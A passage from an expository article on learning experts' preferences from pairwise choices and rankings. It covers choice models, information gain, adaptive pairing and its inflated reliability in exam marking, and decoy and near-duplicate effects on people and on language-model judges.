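Their condition for an exact fit is that each option can be given a positive number so that the odds between any two options shown together equal the ratio of the two options' numbers. The original figures for A, B and C meet this condition with the numbers 6, 1.5 and 1, which give ratios of 4 for A to B, 1.5 for B to C, and 6 for A to C. If the planner instead split evenly between A and C and the other odds stayed the same, no three numbers would work. The numbers may differ between requests, so a planner can put more weight on punctuality for medical supplies than for furniture and still meet the condition.

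Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of collecting data that guarantees an exact fit. For each request, the chosen option comes from one source and the rejected option comes independently from another. An option's utility is then the logarithm of its share of the chosen options divided by its share of the rejected ones. If a plan makes up 20% of the chosen options and 5% of the rejected ones, its utility is the logarithm of 4, or 1.39. Developers can do this by using one program to write good answers and another to write bad ones, though the model will then learn whatever distinguishes the two programs.

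They warn that the fit may fail when someone makes the chosen option by editing the rejected one, because the two are closely related. An experimenter could easily collect such data from experts, for instance by having a planner correct a draft plan and recording the corrected version as the chosen option.

### How many choices the fit needs

Even when a single scale is right, utilities estimated from a limited number of choices will be somewhat wrong. Pukdee and colleagues show that how much this matters depends partly on the margin, which is the difference in utility between the options to be ranked. If A is 2 above B, the model will still rank A first even if its estimate of the difference is off by 1.9. If A is only 0.1 above B, an error of 0.2 can reverse the ranking.

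Connectivity describes how strongly the comparisons link the options. Suppose the planner compares plan A with plan B many times, and plan C with plan D many times, but never compares A or B with C or D. We can't tell from these choices whether A is better than C, however many there are. A single comparison of B with C would link the two groups, but every conclusion about how plans in one group compare with plans in the other would depend on that one answer.

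To measure connectivity, Pukdee and colleagues take any two candidate utility functions and compare how much they differ on the pairs the expert saw with how much they differ on the options the experimenter wants to rank. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio. If it is zero, two functions can agree about everything the expert saw and still disagree about what the experimenter wants to know. Their guaranteed accuracy falls by a term proportional to

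$$\frac{1}{k^2 \lambda}$$

where *k* is the margin and λ is the connectivity. Halving the margin therefore does as much damage to the guarantee as cutting the connectivity to a quarter.

They tried the idea on four public collections of choices between written answers. They trained a simple reward model on 10,000 choices from each and tested all four models on pairs from one of the collections, UltraFeedback.

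| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margin and the highest connectivity, and it did better than the two safety-focused collections. Connectivity clearly doesn't fully explain the results, since PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and did no worse. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of being tested on its own kind of pair. These results give the theory modest support, because there were only four collections and another reward model supplied the correct answers for the test. In the simulations, where the researchers knew the true utilities, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

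### Choices that fit several preferences

When the options have features, connectivity can be zero even if every plan has appeared against every other. Suppose the planner always chooses a plan that is both faster and cheaper than the alternative. The planner would make the same choices whether they cared only about speed, only about cost, or about both, so the data underdetermine the preference.

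Suppose that in every pair one plan arrives an hour earlier and uses two fewer flying hours, and that the planner picks it 88% of the time. Its utility must then be about 2 higher than the other plan's. A weight of 2 on each hour of lateness and 0 on each flying hour gives that difference, but so do weights of 0 and 1, or 1 and 0.5.

The models' predictions differ when the scheduler produces a plan that arrives an hour earlier but takes two hours longer in the air. The model that counts only lateness predicts that the planner will pick it 88% of the time. The model that counts only flying hours predicts 12%, and the mixed model predicts 50%. More pairs with the original differences, where the same plan is better by an hour in lateness and two hours in the air, won't show which model is right, however many the planner sees. Pairs whose differences are in other proportions can help, even when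 one plan is better on both features. If that plan is three hours earlier and one hour shorter in the air, the lateness model predicts that the planner will pick it over 99% of the time, and the flying-hours model predicts 73%. Telling these two models apart this way usually takes several choices, because both predict that the planner will probably pick the same plan.

Fitting software will usually return a single answer anyway, with no sign that it is arbitrary. A common penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which favors small ones. If the penalty is slight, the fitted weights will be 0.4 on each hour of lateness and 0.8 on each flying hour, and the model will give the early plan with the long flight a 23% chance. If the experimenter records lateness in minutes instead of hours, the same penalty raises that chance to 88%, even though the planner's choices and the plans are the same.

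A truthful reason from the planner, such as "because it was on time", would settle the matter, and so would one well-chosen pair.

### Uncertainty and expected information gain

The simplest rule for picking the next pair is to show the one whose outcome is most uncertain under the current model, with a predicted probability nearest 50%. Das, Doppa and colleagues (2018), in *Preference-Guided Planning*, used uncertainty to decide when to ask an expert for advice. Their planning program breaks a task into smaller tasks, and at each stage it assigns a probability to every available way of doing so. It then calculates the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when they are all equal. If the entropy is above a threshold, the program asks the expert, who replies with a rule, such as putting blocks on the table whenever there is room instead of stacking them.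 These are direct queries rather than choices between pairs, but both methods use uncertainty to avoid asking the expert about decisions that already have an obvious answer.

The outcome of a choice can be uncertain because the model has not yet learned what the planner cares about, or because the planner has no preference between the two plans. If two plans have identical features, each has a predicted probability of exactly 50% of being chosen. A rule based only on uncertainty would therefore pick that pair first, even though the planner's answer would not improve the model.

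Expected information gain separates the two causes. It is the uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the experimenter already knew the planner's preference:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}\,[H(\text{answer} \mid \text{preference})]$$

*H* is entropy in bits, and the second term is an average over the preferences the planner might have.

Suppose the planner is equally likely to put lateness first or flying hours first, and clicks on the wrong plan 10% of the time. The two hypotheses predict different choices between the cheap and punctual plans for the Djibouti mission. Before the planner answers, each plan has a 50% chance of being chosen, so the uncertainty about the answer is one bit. If the experimenter knew the preference, the 10% error rate would still leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The expected information gain about the preference is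 the difference, 0.53 bits.

If one plan is both earlier and cheaper, the planner picks it 90% of the time under either hypothesis. The uncertainty about the choice is then 0.47 bits whether or not the experimenter knows the planner's preference, so the gain is zero. The gain is also zero for two identical plans, since the planner picks each one 50% of the time under both hypotheses.

After one answer to the cheap and punctual pair, the favoured hypothesis has a probability of 90%. A second pair that divides the hypotheses in the same way has an expected information gain of only 0.21 bits. If the second answer agrees with the first, the probability rises to about 99%. By then, a pair that tests something else, such as rest quality, is probably a better use of the planner's time.

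The calculation requires a list of possible preferences, each with a probability, and a list of pairs to try. Both lists are short for four ranked features. When a program can generate an enormous number of options, searching for the most informative pair can keep an expert waiting too long.

### MACHOP

Upper-confidence methods use a running tally instead of the full calculation. They come from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler adds a bonus to each machine's average payout, with larger bonuses for machines that have had fewer tries, and plays the machine with the highest total. This balances playing machines that have paid well against trying machines that haven't been tested enough.

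Foschini and colleagues applied this to features in MACHOP (Multi-Armed CHOice Perceptron), which builds on the Choice Perceptron. The Choice Perceptron shows the best option under the current weights and a second option that also scores well but looks different. It requires less difference between the two as the session goes on. Foschini and colleagues found that after a few rounds the second option was often no better than the first on any feature, so the user's answer was easy to guess.

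MACHOP requires the second option to be better than the first on at least one feature. It also gives each feature *i* a score that determines how strongly the two options should differ on it:

$$\text{score}_i = q_i + 2\sqrt{\frac{\log Q}{N_i}}$$

*Q* is the number of pairs so far, *N* is the number in which the two options differed on this feature, and *q* is the share of those *N* pairs in which the user chose the option that was better on the feature.

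Suppose a planner has judged 20 pairs. The planner chose the less late plan in 12 of the 16 pairs that differed in lateness, so lateness has a *q* of 0.75 and a score of 1.6. Only two pairs differed in rest quality, and the planner chose the plan with better rest in one of them, so rest quality has a *q* of 0.5 but a score of 2.9. The next pair should therefore differ in rest quality, even though lateness has so far looked more important.

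Foschini and colleagues tested each method with 100 questions to simulated users, who gave a random wrong label 10% of the time. They measured regret, which here is the difference in cost to the user between the explanation selected with the learned weights and the best available one, divided by the cost of the best one.

| | Sudoku | Logic-grid puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Choice Perceptron | 2.0 | 3.8 |
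| MACHOP | 0.4 | 0.9 |

A regret of 2.0 means that the selected explanation had three times the cost of the best one. MACHOP cut regret by about four fifths. Part of that reduction came from rescaling the features and ruling out one-sided pairs, and the upper-confidence scores then removed about 40% of the regret that was left.

The researchers also ran a study in which 30 people trained MACHOP and the Choice Perceptron on Sudoku explanations, then judged the results on a new puzzle. At each of the puzzle's 56 steps, they chose between the explanation a method had learned to give and the shortest explanation, or said they had no preference. After ten questions, people preferred MACHOP's explanation 25% of the time and the shortest one 52% of the time. After 30 questions, the figures were 71% and 11%, and after 50 they were 73% and 13%. People preferred the Choice Perceptron's explanation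 45% of the time after 30 questions, but only 39% after 50.

These are good results for so few questions, although for the first ten questions, people would have been better off with a default that required no questions. The participants judged explanations by preference, so the study doesn't show that MACHOP's explanations helped anyone solve a Sudoku.

Waiting time is a practical limit. In the simulations, MACHOP took an average of 36 seconds to find each pair for Sudoku and 49 seconds for logic-grid puzzles. Deciding in advance which digit or link to explain cut these times to about 13 and 8 seconds, but raised regret to 0.6 and 1.4. Real people waited three seconds or less on average. The simulations were slower because some of the simulated users preferred complicated explanations that took a long time to compute.

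### What happened in exam marking

Examiners have used adaptive pairing on a large scale, and their experience is the main reason for caution about it. In comparative judgement, teachers or examiners compare students' work in pairs, and a Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into a score for each piece. In adaptive comparative judgement, a program updates the scores after each round and then pairs pieces whose scores are similar.

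Closely matched pairs give more information, because the outcome is predictable when one piece is far better than the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information a choice gives about the difference in utility is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the first piece wins, and this is greatest when *p* is 50%. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes the project at Goldsmiths, University of London, that developed the method. The project's software aimed for pairs in which one piece had two-to-one odds of winning. Judges could tell such pieces apart, and each choice still gave about 90% of the maximum information. This is compatible with Pukdee and colleagues' finding that large margins help, because large margins make it easy to get the order right, while close pairs are better for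 measuring exactly where each piece stands.

In a trial with 357 design portfolios, 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons, which was less than 6% of the possible pairs. The reported reliability was 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This figure is the scale separation reliability, an estimate of how much of the spread in the scores reflects real differences in quality:

$$\text{reliability} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the scores}}{\text{variance of the scores}}$$

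The standard deviation of the portfolios' scores was about 4.45 times the typical error, which gives a reliability of 0.95. Other users of the method reported similar success, and Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) titled their paper *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*.

The reliability formula assumes that the spread of the scores reflects real differences in quality. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can inflate reliability substantially, producing values above 0.8 even from random data, where no such differences existed.

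Hamilton and Tawn explain how this happens. If the program pairs two strong essays of nearly equal quality, one of them has to win, and its score jumps because it has beaten a strong opponent. Enough repeat comparisons would correct the error, but each essay gets only a few. If the judges toss coins, an essay that wins its first few comparisons then meets other lucky winners, and another win pushes its score higher still. An adaptive program avoids pairing a lucky winner with an unlucky loser, which is the comparison most likely to expose the mistake.

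The fitting formula does not include the pairing rule, so the same choices give the same scores whether the pairs were picked adaptively or at random, as Hamilton and Tawn prove. But adaptive pairing makes choices that lead to extreme scores more likely.

Hamilton and Tawn recount that Alastair Pollitt, who had introduced the method, objected in 2015 that the simulations did not represent real data. Tom Bramley and Sylvia Vitello responded with an experiment on 150 English essays from GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at 16. One group of examiners judged adaptive pairs and another judged random pairs, with about 14 judgements per essay in each case. The scores had a standard deviation of 4.65 on the adaptive pairs, 1.77 on the random pairs, and 1.52 when the researchers combined all the data, with 31 judgements per essay. Adaptive pairing had stretched the scale to about three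 times its apparent true width. It also produced a higher reliability figure than the combined data, with fewer than half as many judgements.

The developers encountered the problem themselves. Kimbell reports that two teams of judges separately ranked the same essays for the International Baccalaureate. The reliability was 0.95, but the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.64. The method did better in two studies of mathematics, where reliabilities were around 0.9 and the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87.

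As a remedy, Rangel-Smith and Lynch, two employees of the company that ran the software, recommended in 2018 that paired pieces be 1.5 to 2.5 units of utility apart, with at least 12 to 15 rounds of judging before relying on the reliability figure. Kimbell says that Bramley found a gap of 1.5 sensible and agreed that it would remove the inflation after 15 rounds. But a gap of 1.5 also reduces the information from each choice to about 60% of the maximum, and a gap of 2.5 reduces it to 28%. Bramley also asked "is adaptivity worth it?", since random pairs give a trustworthy answer with a few more rounds. Kimbell, who led the project that created the method, thinks adaptivity is useful if people reduce it instead of removing it.

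A better penalty can also help. Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed the essay data with a penalty that acts as though every essay had won a small fraction of a comparison against every other essay. At one setting, this reduced the spread on the adaptive pairs from 4.60 to 1.91, while the commonly used penalty reduced it only to 3.76. A stronger setting reduced it to 1.43, in line with the combined data, but shrank the spread of scores from random pairs too much. They also proposed a correction based on repeated simulation, which removed most of the bias in their tests. They couldn't apply it to the essays because the exact pairing algorithm wasn't available, which is a good reason for experimenters to publish theirs. In *Adaptive Pairwise Comparison for Educational Measurement*, Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2020) instead designed a selection rule that takes the uncertainty of the scores into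 account.

A preference model with a few feature weights should be less vulnerable than a scale of essays. The adaptive essay study had about 1,080 choices for 150 scores, or about seven per score. A hundred choices between cargo plans would provide 25 for each of four weights, and all the plans would share those weights. The greater danger is that adaptive pairing changes how often the expert sees each pair. If no single scale fits the choices, that alone can change the ranking, as it did for plans B and C.

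Experimenters can guard against both problems by picking some of the pairs at random and using only those to test the model. *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, by Kinnear, Jones and Davies, describes split-halves reliability as the other widely used measure. Experimenters divide the judges into two groups, fit a scale to each group's choices and check how well the scales agree. After an adaptive session, the two halves are not fully independent, because everyone's earlier choices helped to select the pairs. Running the whole session twice with different judges, as in the International Baccalaureate study, avoids this but doubles the judging work.

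Random test pairs also give a fairer measure of held-out accuracy, the share of unseen choices that the model predicts correctly. If the test pairs all have odds of two to one, even a perfect model will predict only 67% of the choices correctly. An experimenter who tests on adaptive pairs may therefore overestimate the scale's reliability and underestimate the model's accuracy.

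## Showing more than two options

An expert who has read four plans knows more about them than a choice between two of them would show. A scheduler can usually generate the extra plans easily, so an experimenter may want to show more than two and ask for a more detailed answer.

The smallest change from comparing pairs is to ask the expert for the best of four options. In best–worst choice, which Jordan Louviere devised at the University of Alberta in 1987, the expert also names the worst. The expert can also rank all four, or start from the machine's ranking and move only the options that seem out of place.

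| Answer about four options | Possible answers | Pairs it decides, out of 6 | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best only | 4 | 3 | 2 bits |
| Best and worst | 12 | 5 | 3.6 bits |
| Full ranking | 24 | 6 | 4.6 bits |

If an expert picks A as the best of four options and D as the worst, then A beats the other three, and B and C both beat D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown. The average information in an answer, in bits, is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers, and it reaches that maximum only if all the answers were equally likely beforehand.

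That condition rarely holds for a list the machine has already ranked. Suppose the expert leaves nine lists in ten unchanged and is equally likely to rearrange the tenth into any of the 23 other possible orders. Each list then yields 0.9 bits on average, less than a well-chosen pair. An unchanged list is also ambiguous, because the expert may have agreed with it or may not have read to the bottom.

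An answer can also reveal much more about the order of the plans than about the preference behind it. Suppose a planner comparing the four plans for the Djibouti mission ranks the four features strictly and prefers a basic crew, and all 24 feature orders are equally likely. Each top priority leads to a different best plan, so the best plan alone gives 2 bits about the feature order. Naming the worst plan as well raises this to 2.4 bits, and a full ranking raises it only to 2.7. When lateness comes first, it alone determines the order of the plans, so the lower places in the ranking reveal nothing more about the feature order. For these plans, most of the extra effort of ranking would be wasted.

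### Reading time and mistakes

The case for larger sets is strongest when reading takes most of the expert's time. Goel and colleagues set aside 45 minutes for each pair of research plans. At that pace, an expert could read four plans in 90 minutes. Ranking all four would give at most 4.6 bits of information, compared with at most 2 bits from judging them as two separate pairs. The advantage shrinks if the expert has to keep rereading plans to compare them.

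An experimenter could also show the same four plans two at a time. This takes six questions if the expert sees every pair, or at most five if the experimenter uses the earlier answers to choose each new pair. With ten plans, showing every pair takes 45 questions, while a good sorting method needs about half as many.

*Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) compared pairwise choices with star ratings and with magnitude estimates, in which people give numbers in proportion to how much they like each item. Answering every pair took the longest in total, though each question was quick. Magnitude estimates took the longest per question. Participants most often said that the ranking from their pairwise choices matched their real preferences. They tended to favour whichever method they had used last, but pairwise choices came out ahead in every order of testing.

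Longer answers leave more room for mistakes. Suppose an expert sorts four plans in their head with five comparisons and gets each comparison wrong 10% of the time. All five will be right in only 59% of rankings. Best–worst choice asks only for the best and worst options, so the expert doesn't have to rank the middle ones, which are often the hardest to tell apart. When asked how they do it, almost everyone describes picking the best and then the worst of the rest, or the other way round.

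### A probability for a whole ranking

Fitting utilities to rankings requires a formula for how likely each ranking is. The usual one is the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. A person picks the best option from the whole set, then the best of those that remain, and so on (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017, *Learning from Comparisons and Choices*).

Give each option a weight *a*, equal to *e* raised to the power of its utility. (These weights belong to whole options, unlike the earlier weights on features.) At each step, the chance of picking an option is its weight divided by the total weight of the options still available. For *k* options in the order 1, 2, …, *k*, the probability of the ranking is

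$$P(1 > 2 > \dots > k) = \prod_{i=1}^{k-1} \frac{a_i}{a_i + a_{i+1} + \dots + a_k}$$

Suppose plans A, B, C and D have weights 4, 2, 1 and 1. The planner puts A first with probability 4/8. B then comes second with probability 2/4, and C comes third with probability 1/2. The ranking A, B, C, D therefore has probability 1/8. The reverse ranking has probability 1/8 × 1/7 × 2/6 = 1/168.

With only two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. If the expert names only the best option, the experimenter uses the first factor and drops the rest. The model assumes that people rank from the top down. Someone who starts with the worst option and works upwards will generally produce rankings with different probabilities.

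### Why one ranking is not six choices

A ranking of four options gives the order of six pairs. An experimenter who enters these as six pairwise choices and fits the Bradley–Terry model as before treats them as independent observations, which they are not. Once the expert has put A above B and B above C, A must also be above C. Six separate choices could come out in 64 ways, but 40 of those contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, so a ranking can produce only the other 24.

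A single mistake can also make several pairs wrong. If the planner misreads the delivery date of the worst plan and puts it first, three of the six pairs are wrong.

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking of four options as three successive choices: the best of all four, the best of the remaining three, and the better of the last two. When the options are equally attractive, a full ranking gives as much information about the utilities as about 3.8 independent pairwise choices, while naming only the best gives as much as 1.5. If the model is right, splitting each ranking into six pairs still gives sound estimates of the utilities with enough data, but the standard errors the software reports will be too small, by about 23% when the options are equally attractive.

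Longer rankings widen the gap between the number of pairs and the reduction in required sample size. Negahban and colleagues studied learning many users' preferences together, and showed that the required sample size falls by a factor of *k* if each user ranks *k* items. Going from four options to ten multiplies *k* by 2.5 but the number of pairs by 7.5.

Splitting a ranking into pairs can also inflate a model's measured accuracy. If A over B and B over C are used for fitting and A over C is used for testing, the model can infer the test choice from the other two. All the pairs from one ranking should go in the same set.

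### Near-duplicate plans

The Plackett–Luce model is based on Luce's choice axiom, so it assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is on the screen. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A common argument for showing only pairs is that there are then no other options on the screen to affect the choice. *Hybrid-MST* (2018), a paper on choosing which pairs to show, repeats the claim that answers to comparison questions are more stable because irrelevant alternatives don't easily affect them.

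In the standard counterexample, commuters are equally likely to travel by car or by red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus on the same route. If the odds between the car and the red bus have to stay even, and the two buses are equally popular, each option now gets a third of the commuters. But a bus's color gives no one a reason to stop driving, so half should still drive, with a quarter on each bus.

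A scheduler can easily produce the same situation. Suppose planners split evenly between a cheap plan and a punctual plan, and the scheduler adds a copy of the cheap plan that takes off five minutes later. The punctual plan should keep its 50%, and the two cheap plans should get 25% each. A model fitted to those choices gives the punctual plan twice the weight of either cheap plan. It therefore predicts that 67% of planners will pick the punctual plan when the only alternative is one cheap plan, but the true figure is 50%.

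Near-duplicates can even make a less popular kind of answer score higher than a more popular one. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2023) gives an example in which 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another. If people choose from two answers of the popular kind and one of the other, the popular answers get 30% of the choices each and the less popular one gets 40%. A reward model fitted to these choices will score the less popular kind higher, and an AI system trained on those scores will learn to produce answers that most people like less.

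They tested this with answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also stood in for the human judges, instructed to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It chose GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time, whether it was given one answer from each model or one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of tests, while the one trained on sets of four did so in less than half.

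The arithmetic is the same as for the buses. Three similar answers that share 70% of the choices get about 23% each, less than the 30% for the single short answer. The test used one question and simulated judges, but the failure doesn't depend on a psychological quirk, so there is little reason to think human judges with the same split of tastes would prevent it.

Breaking each choice into pairs doesn't help. A judge who picks one of the three informative answers gives it one win over the short answer, while a judge who picks the short answer gives it three wins, one over each informative answer. If seven of ten choices go to an informative answer and three go to the short one, the informative answers get seven wins and the short one gets nine. Full rankings would avoid the problem here if each judge ranked the three informative answers all above or all below the short one. The informative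 answers would then win 21 of the 30 comparisons, which is the correct 70%.

Xu and colleagues also work out how large a majority must prefer one kind of option for the reward model to rank that kind higher. Suppose the program that generates the options produces the popular kind 80% of the time. If people choose between pairs, any majority is enough. If they choose from sets of four, about 66% of people must prefer the popular kind, so a generator that mostly produces what people like makes their preference harder to learn.

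Even when people compare only two options at a time, a model that pools many pairs can change how it ranks those two when the data include a third. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulated choices among options called R, B and G. A system trained by the usual method on choices between R and B almost always produced B, the majority's favourite. When the data also included comparisons with G, it almost always produced R. A maximal lottery, which is a voting rule based on the majorities between pairs, chose B in both cases.

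### Decoys

Near-duplicates take choices away from similar options. A decoy, though hardly anyone picks it, can make people more likely to pick one of the other options, the target. The decoy is clearly worse than the target but not clearly worse than the remaining option, the competitor.

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, showed this with 153 business students choosing among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and televisions. In one version of the beer question, the target cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, while the competitor cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. The decoy cost the same as the target but had a rating of only 40. In comparisons between groups of students, adding a decoy raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points. The difference was smaller when 93 of the students made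 the choices again two weeks later without the decoys: the target's share was 56% with a decoy and 53% without. The researchers suspected that many students were repeating their earlier answers.

This is a more serious problem for choice models than the bus example, because adding an option made an existing one more popular. Luce's axiom requires a new option to take choices from the existing ones in proportion to their shares. Models that allow for similar options relax that requirement, but nearly all of them still assume that a new option can't increase an existing one's share.

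The decoy may work by changing how large the differences look. A beer with a rating of 40 stretches the range of quality, so the gap between 50 and 70 may seem less important. Decoys of this type raised the target's share by 13 points. But stretching the range further, with a rating of 30, had no greater effect, so the range can't be the whole explanation. Huber and colleagues also suggest that people may compare the options two at a time and choose the one with the most wins. In that case, the decoy gives the target an extra win.

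Later researchers found the same effect with other choices. *Deviations of rational choice* recounts an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky in which 36% of people chose a nice pen over six dollars. When a plain pen was also an option, 2% took it, and the share choosing the nice pen rose to 46%.

Whether a transport plan is a decoy can depend on the planner's preferences. The second Djibouti plan is later than the first and has more flying hours, but it has the best rest stops, so a planner who cares about rest may think it the best of the four. If a planner cares only about lateness and flying hours, the second plan is clearly worse than the first but not clearly worse than the third, so it could push them towards the first. An experimenter can't remove such a decoy beforehand without already knowing the preference they are trying to learn.

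### Whether experts and AI judges are affected

In *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent*, Heydari, Meyer and Chabris (2025) tested whether experts know their own priorities well enough to ignore a decoy. They asked 1,256 doctors, nurses and other clinicians to decide which of several imaginary Covid-19 patients should get the only ventilator.

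| Patient | Chance of survival with the ventilator | Life expectancy after survival |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 11 years |
| B | 21% | 15 years |
| D | 16% | 13 years |

Patient D is worse off than B on both measures but has a longer life expectancy than A. Among clinicians who saw only A and B, 37% chose B. Among those who saw all three, 45% chose B and 1% chose D. This eight-point shift is close to the one Huber and colleagues found among students choosing beer and televisions, so professional training apparently offers limited protection against it.

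Judged by survival chance multiplied by life expectancy, which gives 2.75 years for A and 3.15 for B, the decoy moved the clinicians towards the better choice. It is still a problem for preference learning, because the same clinicians would appear to value life expectancy more or less highly depending on who else was on the list.

The effect doesn't always appear. Heydari and colleagues found it when laypeople allocated a ventilator, where B's share rose from 38% to 48%, but not when laypeople allocated a dose of remdesivir to nearly identical patients. They also tested laypeople for a compromise effect, in which adding an extreme option makes a middling one more popular, and found none. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* lists decoy effects in gambles, perceptual judgements, animals and slime mould, but acknowledges recent doubts about how robust the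 effect is in consumer choice. It usually doesn't appear when people taste a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room instead of reading a numerical quality rating.

LEAP's planners are more exposed to this effect than most experts, because they choose from numerical tables of the kind that produce it. Experts who read whole lesson plans may be less susceptible. But a written answer can be a decoy even if nobody has listed its features. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* points out that Huber and colleagues originally defined decoys in terms of whole options, so the definition requires only that one option in the set beats the decoy and another doesn't. A copy of answer A with a factual error added would qualify, because it is plainly worse than A but not necessarily worse than B.

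AI developers often use language models as judges in place of people, and how these judges rank two answers can also depend on what else is in the set. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had two Llama 3 models rank sets of three answers from the UltraFeedback collection. They then replaced one answer with another and checked whether the order of the remaining two had reversed. The order reversed in 10.5% of cases for the smaller model and 7.1% for the larger one when the replaced answer came last in the set, and in 17.0% and 13.5% when it came first. Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, but the gap between the two arrangements shows that position matters as well as content.

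The judges were also inconsistent when they compared pairs. The judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C in 10.8% of cases for the smaller model and 7.6% for the larger. Tripathi and colleagues tested language models, and Xu and colleagues simulated their judges, so neither result shows how human experts would choose among several AI-written answers.

A choice model can include these effects explicitly. *DeepHalo* (2026) builds on a way of writing the utility of option *j* in a set *S* as a sum:

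$$u_j(S) = v_j(\varnothing) + \sum_{k} v_j(\{k\}) + \sum_{k<l} v_j(\{k,l\}) + \dots$$

The first term is the option's utility regardless of the others. Each term in the next sum is the change in that utility from also showing one other option *k*, and later terms cover combinations of options. The term for *k* is positive if *k* is a decoy for *j* and negative if *k* is a near-duplicate that draws choices away. When all the terms after the first are zero, the Plackett–Luce model's assumption holds.

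This flexibility requires a lot of data. Ten plans have ten utilities and 90 effects of one plan on another, before counting the effects of combinations. With one expert and a hundred choices, it is more practical to remove near-duplicates before showing the set, and to record every displayed option with the expert's answer so that somebody can check for context effects later.

### LEAP's ranking screen

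LEAP switched from single choices to ranked lists because its experts found the strict order of features too rigid. The program ranked a set of plans by what it had learned so far, and the expert moved any plan in the wrong place. Yaman and colleagues treated a move as an exception to the feature order when the expert preferred a plan that was worse on the most important feature but better on the second.

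Suppose LEAP ranks plans by flying time first and delay second. It puts a plan with 10.0 flying hours and a 60-hour delay above one with 10.3 flying hours and a 20-hour delay, and the expert swaps them. LEAP records the best values in the pair (10.0 flying hours and a 20-hour delay) and the differences between the plans (0.3 flying hours and 40 hours of delay). It labels the pair as a case in which flying time should not count.

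LEAP gives these examples to C4.5, a program that builds decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether the difference in flying time is below some threshold, in which each answer leads to another question or to a conclusion. In LEAP's trade-off tree, the conclusion is whether to compare the pair using the original order of features or a shortened one that leaves out the most important feature. LEAP rebuilds the tree as the expert adds exceptions and uses it to rank the next set of plans.

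C4.5 can only set thresholds at values that appear in its examples. If the expert has overruled a saving of 0.3 flying hours and accepted one of 0.9, the true threshold could be anywhere between them. The reorderings showed which exceptions mattered but not their exact thresholds, so LEAP displayed the finished tree and let the expert change the thresholds directly.

Yaman and colleagues limited the trees to the two most important features, because their experts had led them to think the trade-off between them mattered most. They also limited each learning session to three sets of missions. The method depends on the expert noticing what is wrong with the list, so a good plan near the bottom can't produce an exception if the expert stops reading before it.

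### When the exceptions form a circle

A strict order of features always produces a consistent ranking, but a trade-off tree may not, because it can apply different rules to different pairs. An example is the earlier rule that flying time comes first unless saving less than 0.5 hours causes more than 24 hours of delay. The scheduler offers three plans.

| Plan | Flying hours | Hours late |
|---|---|---|
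| P | 10.0 | 60 |
| Q | 10.4 | 30 |
| R | 10.8 | 0 |

P saves 0.4 flying hours compared with Q but arrives 30 hours later. The saving is below the threshold, so flying time doesn't count and Q wins. Q also saves 0.4 flying hours compared with R and arrives 30 hours later, so R wins. But P saves 0.8 flying hours compared with R, which is above the threshold, so flying time counts and P wins, even though it arrives 60 hours later. Q beats P, R beats Q, and P beats R, so no ranking agrees with all three comparisons.

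LEAP deals with this by ranking plans by how many of the others they beat, and breaking ties with the original order of features. Here each plan beats one other, so all three tie. The original order puts flying time first, which makes the ranking P, Q, R. The top plan saves 48 minutes of flying time but arrives two and a half days late, and the ranking is the same as LEAP would have produced without the exception.

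Counting wins also makes the ranking depend on which other plans are in the list. Suppose the scheduler adds plan S, with 10.45 flying hours and a 31-hour delay. S is slightly worse than Q on both features. S beats P because P saves 0.45 flying hours but adds 29 hours of delay. S loses to R for the same kind of reason. Q and R now have two wins each, while P and S have one. The original order breaks the ties, so the ranking becomes Q, R, P, S.

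Plan S is a decoy for Q and has moved Q from second place to first, as Huber and colleagues' explanation based on counting wins would predict. Here the decoy affects the program, even if the expert is perfectly consistent.

The program can at least detect the problem by checking for ties. If every comparison has a winner, two plans can have the same number of wins only when the comparisons contain a circle, which means the rule is inconsistent. When LEAP finds a tie, it could ask the expert to choose among the plans in the circle instead of falling back on the original order.

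## Whether the chosen option is the better one

The case for steering a system by experts' choices has two premises: experts can recognise the better of two options, and their choices reflect what they recognise. The conclusion is that a model that predicts their choices will give higher scores to better options. Either premise can be false. Even if both are true, the conclusion can fail, because the model will have to score options unlike any the experts judged.

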